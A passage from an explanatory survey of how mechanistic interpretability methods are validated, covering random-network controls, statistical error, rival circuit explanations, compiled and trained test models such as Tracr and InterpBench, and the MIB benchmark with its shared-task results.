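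The results were stronger on the IOI task with Pythia, a family of small language models. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear mappings aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. They also aligned it, somewhat less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. An algorithm can therefore appear to explain how a model does a task that the model can't do.

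These scores came from test sentences that the mapping had not seen in training. When the test sentences also used new names, IIA was low, so the mapping had probably learned facts about particular names. Testing on new names, or the equivalent for another task, is an easy way to detect this failure.

### How far to restrict the mapping

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. A rotation can do little computation, so a high score is more likely to reflect computation in the model. The Pythia results give this some support. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly from the start, while the score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

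Restricting the mapping also means assuming that models store variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no exception in a pretrained large language model, but they point to small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. In their view, whether a network implements an algorithm is relative to the class of mappings permitted, and the choice of class should depend on the purpose of the explanation. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which class to use for a given purpose. Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because simple mappings may miss real variables, complex ones may find variables that aren't there, and there is no principled way to balance the two risks. Researchers had the same argument, also unresolved, about how complex a probe should be.

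Linear mappings, too, now appear able to produce variables that aren't in the model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where a mapping joins a direction that tells inputs apart to an unrelated direction that changes the output. This resembles the dormant pathway, except that the model may normally use both directions for separate purposes. The paper proves that an invertible linear mapping can always join them this way if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction and tightly enough clustered. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

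To demonstrate this, they invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Yet they found a mapping for Pythia-1B under which changing the subject's gender switched the verb between singular and plural. The mapping was only slightly more flexible than the one in DAS, adding a linear transformation of two coordinates after the rotation.

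Unlike that rule, the algorithm in the second example is one that other researchers had considered plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, and it might do so with a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 doesn't. If the model uses such a variable, replacing its value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping could.

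The researchers then removed the two dimensions the mapping had found. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated. Still, nearly half of all such additions involve a carry, so removing the variable that records it should have lowered accuracy more.

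They also moved the activations to points across the plane of these two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject of an English sentence is singular or plural, the singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and the plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. But the additions with and without a carry both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and the regions that raised or lowered it by ten were in a different direction. This difference was not apparent from the high IIA, but it was easy to see once they plotted the two dimensions.

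## Random controls, statistical error and rival explanations

Sutter and colleagues could align an algorithm with untrained models that couldn't do the task. Neuroscientists had met a similar problem years earlier. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. For each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the image), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. Sixteen voxels showed a significant difference at the 0.001 level, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

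At that level, a voxel with no real response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeming to have one, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false hits. Neighbouring voxels tend to have similar values, so false hits come in clusters that look like brain activity. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at much looser thresholds. In the journal version of the study, they report that about a quarter of the relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no such correction.

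### When a correction is not enough

Testing many parts of a language model for a pattern can produce false positives. Suppose a researcher tests whether activations along 20 directions in each of a model's 12 layers are correlated with the sentiment of a text. If none of the 240 directions is related to sentiment, about 240 × 0.05 = 12 of them will still be significant at the 0.05 level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99.99%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, the chance of any false positive is at most 5%.

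*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test of this kind on a version of BERT with random weights. Some directions correlated significantly with the sentiment of film reviews, but the correlations were weak, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. The correction won't remove a probe's success on a random network, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. The network gives the word "wonderful" the same vector each time, and its layers scramble that vector without destroying it, so a probe can learn which scrambled patterns go with positive reviews. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that training put the information there.

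A random control deals with this by running the same analysis on many networks with random weights. If the trained network scores better than nearly all of them, the result is unlikely to come from the input and the architecture alone:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + all random networks)

If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Even 20 random networks are enough for significance if none of them matches the trained one.

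In one experiment, researchers trained sentiment probes on every layer of BERT and on 100 randomised copies. Probes on all the trained layers did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger study might well find a significant difference. With probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words.

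Researchers can also randomise only part of a model. In one study of whether Pythia-160M represents geography, researchers kept its trained word vectors, randomised the later layers, and trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model, and the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. If the researchers had compared the trained layers only with guessing, they would have credited those layers with geographic information that was already in the word vectors.

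Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomised-weights test of saliency maps, mentioned earlier, in 2018. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probes, which randomise the labels instead of the weights. Each word gets an arbitrary label, so a probe can predict these labels well only by memorising words. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels, the 97% would be little evidence of what the model represents.

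### SAEs trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a random control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several kinds of random copy. Some copies had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, some kept only the trained word vectors, and some were the models before training. They also included a case where the method should fail, in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

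A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens activated each feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for the fresh random vectors were close to chance. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. The description scores for trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference.

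Many features of the random models were easy to describe because they were trivial. One feature of an untrained model fired on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, students' papers or the papers a driver has to carry. A description that mentions the word will score well, even though the feature responds to the word regardless of its meaning.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

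H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract features. In random models it tended to stay lower. Entropy isn't enough by itself, because it was also high with the fresh random vectors, where the features fired on all sorts of tokens and the descriptions were poor. What set the trained model apart was that some of its features fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

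This study shows that an average description score cannot show whether SAEs have found anything in a trained model. As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that SAEs find nothing there. They suspect that random models do well because text already consists of a few items at a time from a very large vocabulary, which is the kind of structure SAEs are designed to detect. Random layers may preserve that structure or even strengthen it. Experiments with toy data gave some support to both ideas.

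### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and tested whether four SAE designs could recover those features. When all the features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The best design recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

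For real activations, whose correct features are unknown, they trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. The table shows results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
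|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a concept, such as sentiment, from the single most predictive feature, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures how well swapping feature values changes one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving other facts alone. Korznikov and colleagues also scored the features' descriptions, and the SAE whose decoder stayed close to its random start averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

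They summarise these results by saying that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs. But that summary uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. Across three model layers, two SAE designs and five baselines, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, the comparisons that weren't significant are weak evidence that the baselines perform as well as trained SAEs.

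The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowered explained variance to 0.69 and editing to 0.68, but even that allows a similarity of about 0.3. I put more weight on the fully random decoder, which did much worse than the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing but came close on probing. The probing result probably has the same cause as the salmon's brain activity. With 73,728 features to choose from, at least one is likely to match almost any concept fairly well.

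The editing score averages how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, the baselines scored about the same as the trained SAEs because hardly any of the edits worked. Every SAE in those layers scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One of the Llama baselines had failed to train, with an explained variance of zero, and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

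### Many perfect explanations for one small network

A trained network can beat every random control and still have several explanations that fit it equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted these explanations for a network small enough to search completely, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. The network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

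They searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of these computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 sets of interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and used interchange interventions to find where in the network each might be implemented. Both algorithms fitted, and 159 mappings had perfect interchange intervention accuracy even after the researchers kept only the minimal ones.

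These totals overstate how varied the explanations are, because two circuits count as different if they differ by one connection. But the explanations include different algorithms as well as different locations for the same algorithm, so some of the differences are substantial. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. The larger counts are underestimates, because the researchers had to skip the densest circuits. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The number fell as the operations increased from one to four, with no clear change after that.

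It's hard to know what this means for language models, which are much larger but also learn many more tasks. The researchers also tried a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were still tiny, and they couldn't search the rest. A transformer trained on ordinary text might be more constrained than any of these networks, but the researchers point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

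### Two reasons for rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if someone changed an activation. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that don't matter. This depends on which questions the researchers ask and which candidates they allow, as well as on the network.

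Explanations may not be identifiable because of underspecification, where the data fit many models. This mainly affects methods that look for patterns without intervening, such as probes and SAEs. The usual remedy is to allow fewer candidates, for example by using only simple probes. In overdetermination, the network itself contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and the remedy is to ask more questions.

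For example, suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers ablate only one unit by setting it to 0, the output is still correct. Circuits containing only A, only B or both therefore all get perfect faithfulness scores. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves A and B tied, and no general rule about simplicity can break the tie because the two units are interchangeable.

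Intervening on one unit at a time solves the problem. If the input is 0 and researchers set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A, which leaves the circuit with both. More tests can never increase the number of perfect explanations, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which tests will reduce it. In the XOR study, 159 mappings remained even after interchange interventions.

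### Circuits that change with the data

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat the search and see whether they get the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, matching verbs to subjects, and completing a date range with a later year. They used edge attribution patching and several of its variants, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection because patching them one by one would take too long.

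They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges each with 15 in common score 15/25, or 0.6. To imitate collecting a new dataset, they randomly resampled the original prompts 100 times, allowing repeats within each sample. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Overlap was higher, about 0.8, when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. Oddly, rewording prompts mattered less than resampling them, but the averages aren't strictly comparable because the paraphrasing figure leaves out the verb task.

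Part of the variation comes from the model. Even when Méloux and colleagues patched each connection of GPT-2 small exactly, the effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half the mean. The gradient estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean. When a method keeps only the highest-scoring connections, small changes in these averages can change which ones it keeps.

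The settings mattered even more than the data. On the date task, a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 shared only three edges, yet each agreed with the full model on about 80% of prompts. For one of the Llama models on IOI, changing the estimation method reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.07, or a single shared edge. This is weaker evidence because the IOI circuits for this model were all poor, giving a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

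Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. This overlap measure gives every edge the same weight, so a circuit could fail the test because its many minor edges change, even if its few important ones never do. Separately reporting how often each edge appears would help.

### Which remedy fits which failure

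Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits don't prove that an explanation is unidentifiable. Some of the variation might disappear with more data or a better estimate. In the date task, both circuits also disagreed with the model on a fifth of prompts, so the true explanation might be a third circuit or not a circuit at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

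| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 12 false hits in 240 tests | Correct for the number of tests, resample the data and report the uncertainty |
| Misspecification | Even the best circuit gets many prompts wrong | Report the remaining error and consider other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | A alone and B alone both look perfect | Allow fewer candidates or add interventions, and report every explanation that survives |
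| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe's accuracy presented as evidence that the model computes something | Add a random control, and make a weaker claim or run the missing intervention |

A remedy for one failure can leave the others untouched. More prompts would give a better estimate of how well A alone reproduces the network's output, for instance, but the estimate would only get closer to 100%. Random controls have limits too. A network with random weights can show that training made a difference, but not which of two explanations of the trained network is right. (Shi and colleagues' comparisons with random circuits, described earlier, are closer to that question because they keep the trained network and change the explanation.)

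### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers see no need for a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian. These describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. In the dispute over dormant pathways, defenders of DAS likewise argued that the directions it finds are useful for prediction and control.

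Whether this works depends on what people want to do with the explanation. If the clinic's model has two redundant groups of heads that detect the phone signature, as in the earlier example, an explanation that mentions only one of them predicts the model's labels perfectly. But an engineer who used it to remove the shortcut would ablate only that group, and the signature would still lead the model to label messages urgent. Explanations that mention different groups of heads predict different results for such an experiment, unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which always predict the same results.

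Someone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm needs identifiability, because without it the evidence can't show which algorithm that is. Someone who takes the pragmatic view doesn't need identifiability but still needs random controls. If a company chooses an SAE because one of its features predicts refusals with 70% accuracy, it should check how well the best feature of an SAE with a random decoder predicts them. In Korznikov and colleagues' probing test, the two kinds of SAE differed by three percentage points.

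## Models with a known mechanism and shared benchmarks

A random control tests a tool on a system that lacks the mechanism in question. Researchers can also test the tool on a model with a known mechanism that they built in. Otherwise, they can grade it against a circuit that people worked out by hand, such as the IOI circuit, but such circuits may be wrong. The IOI circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so a tool that disagrees with it might be right.

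### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does, and others collect information from selected positions, as an attention head does.

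One example program calculates, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each character with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr compiles it as follows:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with a node for each operation, and lists the values each node can take.
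2. It translates each node into an MLP or an attention head from a library of hand-built parts.
3. It assigns the parts to layers so that each one runs after the parts it depends on.
4. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has a residual stream of only 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the marks and the running share. One MLP and one attention head perform all the computation.

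Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations, and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a compressed version of the residual stream. The "x"-counting model still worked with six numbers instead of 14. A compressed model that sorted numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but it no longer followed the compiled design, so that design was no longer a reliable reference for testing tools. The compressed model stored each item's target position as a single number, while the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on a compiled model as a minimum requirement for a tool.

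### Two correct circuits for one program

The correct circuit depends on the ablation even for the "x"-counting model, which Miller and colleagues call X-Proportion. The connection mentioned earlier, which carries only token positions, runs directly from the input to the attention head. The head gets the marks from the MLP. Patching from another prompt preserves the positions, but zero ablation destroys them, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation.

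In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit discovery methods on two models, X-Proportion and one that reverses its input. One method was ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time and removes those that make little difference. All three methods used patching or an approximation to it, but the reference list they were compared with contained the connections that matter under zero ablation, and none of the methods matched it fully.

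Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison after adapting two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components. All three methods scored perfectly on both models when the answer key listed the connections needed under patching. The methods had scored lower before because they left out connections that made no difference under the intervention they used.

### Training a model to follow a circuit

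Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained small transformers to follow circuits chosen in advance. Their collection has 86 models, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. The researchers assign each step of the circuit to a component of the new model, or in the IOI case to a whole layer. Training then rewards the model for three things:

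- It gives the right answers.
- Interchange interventions on the assigned components change the output as the circuit predicts.
- Interchange interventions on any other component leave the output unchanged.

Earlier training of this kind lacked the last condition, so a model could pass every intervention on the assigned components while others also influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of intervention succeeded every time on held-out data. Models trained this way have weight distributions similar to those of ordinary transformers trained on the same task.

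To test a circuit discovery method, researchers have it rank all the connections in a model by importance. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Suppose a model has five connections, and the two in the circuit rank first and third. There are six ways to pair a connection in the circuit with one outside it, and the circuit connection ranks higher in five of them, so the score is 0.83. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

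ACDC did significantly better on the 16 models than subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did badly, but EAP-IG, a version that averages gradients at several points between two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

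The poor results for EAP and subnetwork probing may be an artefact of the test models. Both methods rely on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until every intervention succeeded. This weakens their argument that a method that fails on InterpBench won't be faithful on the most capable models. A method that succeeds on InterpBench may not succeed on language models either, because each InterpBench model does one small task, while a language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks.

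The answer key also has the same limit as the one for X-Proportion. Patching components outside the circuit or replacing their values with averages has no effect, but setting some of them to zero does. Training only ensures that swapping in values from other inputs makes no difference, so a component can still add a constant that the model depends on.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

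*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses ordinary trained models, namely GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. The benchmark includes only model-task pairs in which the model is at least 75% accurate. Part of the test data is private, and the private IOI prompts use names that don't appear in the public data.

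The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, entrants submit circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. The organisers replace everything outside each circuit with activations from a fixed counterfactual prompt and calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the counterfactual, and "nothing" means that the whole model is patched. They then plot faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

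Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at every size up to half the model, and 1 above that. Its CPR is 0.75 and its CMD is 0.25. If a second method's circuits have a faithfulness of 2 up to half the model, and 1 above that, its CPR is 1.5 and its CMD is 0.5. The second method scores better on CPR but worse on CMD, because its smaller circuits favour the right answer twice as strongly as the full model does.

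*MIB* found that the best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods and mask optimisation, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the model to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the private data and AUROC on InterpBench. The table shows some of the baseline methods.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Llama on easy science questions |
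|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| EAP, using averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| EAP, using counterfactuals | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG on inputs did worst of the four attribution methods on the known circuit but tied for the best score on both other tests. EAP with averages did well on the known circuit but poorly on GPT-2. It estimates the effect of replacing activations with averages, while the benchmark uses counterfactuals, so its poor score may partly reflect the mismatch that Miller and colleagues described. Scores from the different tests aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to expect the best method on a known circuit to be the best on a trained model.

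### Finding variables

The other track tests whether a method can locate a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list of options. An entrant submits a reversible mapping of a layer's activations and specifies which dimensions supposedly hold the variable. The score is interchange intervention accuracy. This track adds RAVEL, a set of questions about cities in which the variables are a city's country, continent and language.

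The table gives accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent | Country | Carrying a one | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS (learned rotation) | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) | 77% (91%) |
| Learned mask on raw dimensions | 68% (80%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) | 66% (73%) |
| Learned mask on SAE features | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) | 58% (65%) |
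| Whole activation | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) | 46% (68%) |

DAS, which learns from the proposed algorithm's predictions, did best. SAE features did no better than the raw dimensions of the activation, and when averaged over layers, they did worse in all 12 comparisons that Arad and colleagues report for Llama and Gemma. The comparison is fairly direct because both methods use the same selection procedure and differ only in whether it is applied to SAE features or raw dimensions.

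The low scores for carrying a one are harder to interpret. The methods may have missed the carry variable, or the model may add without using one. The addition experiment in *Parasite Features*, described earlier, makes the second explanation plausible for Llama. If the model doesn't use a carry variable, a low score is the correct result, and a method that scored higher would be worse.

### What the 2025 shared task improved

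The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the variable track.

One circuit team combined existing methods by averaging the scores from three versions of EAP with those from a mask initialized from EAP-IG's scores. For GPT-2 on IOI, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. Patching every connection exactly, which takes much longer, gave 2.30.

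Another team noticed that a connection can help on some prompts and hurt on others. They resampled the training prompts, dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign, and controlled how many of the remaining ones were positive. This raised Llama's CPR on IOI from 2.08 to 2.39. On multiple-choice questions, their method also gave Llama a higher CPR than EAP-IG on inputs (1.22 against 1.05), but a much worse CMD (0.45 against 0.14). The multiple-choice test has only 50 private prompts, so small differences mean little.

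A third team scored whole paths from input to output. On IOI, their CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best. The benchmark didn't measure how much computation each method needed.

In the variable track, the entrants added non-linear functions to DAS during training. Accuracy for Llama rose from 75% to 84% on continents and from 58% to 70% on countries, but didn't improve on carrying a one. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear mapping may learn the variable itself, as in the experiments on untrained models, and call for more controls. The leaderboard has no such control, so a high score doesn't show whether a method found the variable in the model or created it.

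### A record score and what produced it

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reached the top of the circuit leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method gives every component a score. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to strengthen the right answer. Each circuit therefore contains all the smaller ones.

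A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. An average of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the models do. Arora and colleagues trained their method to maximise the logit difference, and CPR rises with that difference without limit.

They point out this flaw themselves, and also note that the area under the curve depends mostly on large circuits. Circuits with at most a tenth of the connections account for only a tenth of the range, although they are the ones people could hope to read. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness has to reach 1 when the circuit includes everything. They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often the right answer still scores higher than the alternative and gives small circuits more weight. Their method also did well on this measure, so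 excess strength isn't its only advantage.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares Matryoshka attribution with a rival method on circuits made of whole components, and attributes most of Matryoshka attribution's higher CPR to overshooting the full model. Across 12 combinations of model and task, CMD averaged about 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution and 0.24 for the rival (calculated from summed values of 1 − CMD of 1.0 and 9.1). Random rankings averaged about 0.72 in the shared task, but the comparison is rough because the test data and types of circuit differed. The paper introduces the rival method, so its choice of measure isn't neutral, but CMD was part of the benchmark from the start.

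Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help the model do a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. For example, if the clinic wanted to understand how its model uses the phone signature, a circuit that relied on the signature five times as strongly as the model does would be a poor explanation.

### What a leaderboard can rank

A leaderboard ranks methods on a given measure using the same models, prompts and ablation, so researchers can change one part of a method and see the effect. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient calculation in two of the benchmark's attribution methods and keeps the rest of the test unchanged. Without a shared benchmark, methods are difficult to compare because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, developers optimise them for different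 things, such as reconstruction, faithfulness or speed.

The circuit that scores highest on a shared benchmark may not be the mechanism the model uses. Models with known circuits show how misleading a faithfulness score can be. Geng and colleagues took ten InterpBench models and altered each known circuit by swapping some of its components for others. On one model, scoring by zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit matched the model's answers on unseen prompts 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit. Scoring by ordinary patching ranked the worse circuit higher in only 1.1% of comparisons on that model, and the difference in how often the two circuits matched the model's answers was tiny.

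*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing circuit benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit, but not whether it can explain what the circuit's components do. The paper builds on InterpBench to grade AI agents on these explanations as well.

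## The cost of formulating and checking a mechanistic account

When researchers build a model to follow a known program, they have the correct explanation from the start. For an ordinary model, they must first write an explanation detailed enough for a test to prove it wrong. Causal scrubbing, for example, needs a hypothesis about every path that matters. Few researchers run the strictest tests in full, largely because few explanations are this precise.

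*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) shows how much detail a small case requires. It tests an existing account of a one-block transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The account has three steps:

1. The embeddings represent a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, w = 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
2. The attention layer and the first half of the MLP combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
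3. The second half of the MLP and the unembedding calculate cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, add up the five cosines and choose the c with the highest total. All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer.

Even this description was not precise enough to test. The researchers also had to choose how to round the values in step 1 and which internal states in step 2 to count as equivalent. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) adds that the original account lacked an explanation of how the MLP performs its part of the computation.

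### Hours per prompt

The best figures for human effort come from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict the outputs of a model's MLPs from a small number of active features. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features. An attribution graph shows which features are active on a given prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the output. Researchers then label the features, group similar ones by hand and look for a mechanism.

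The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

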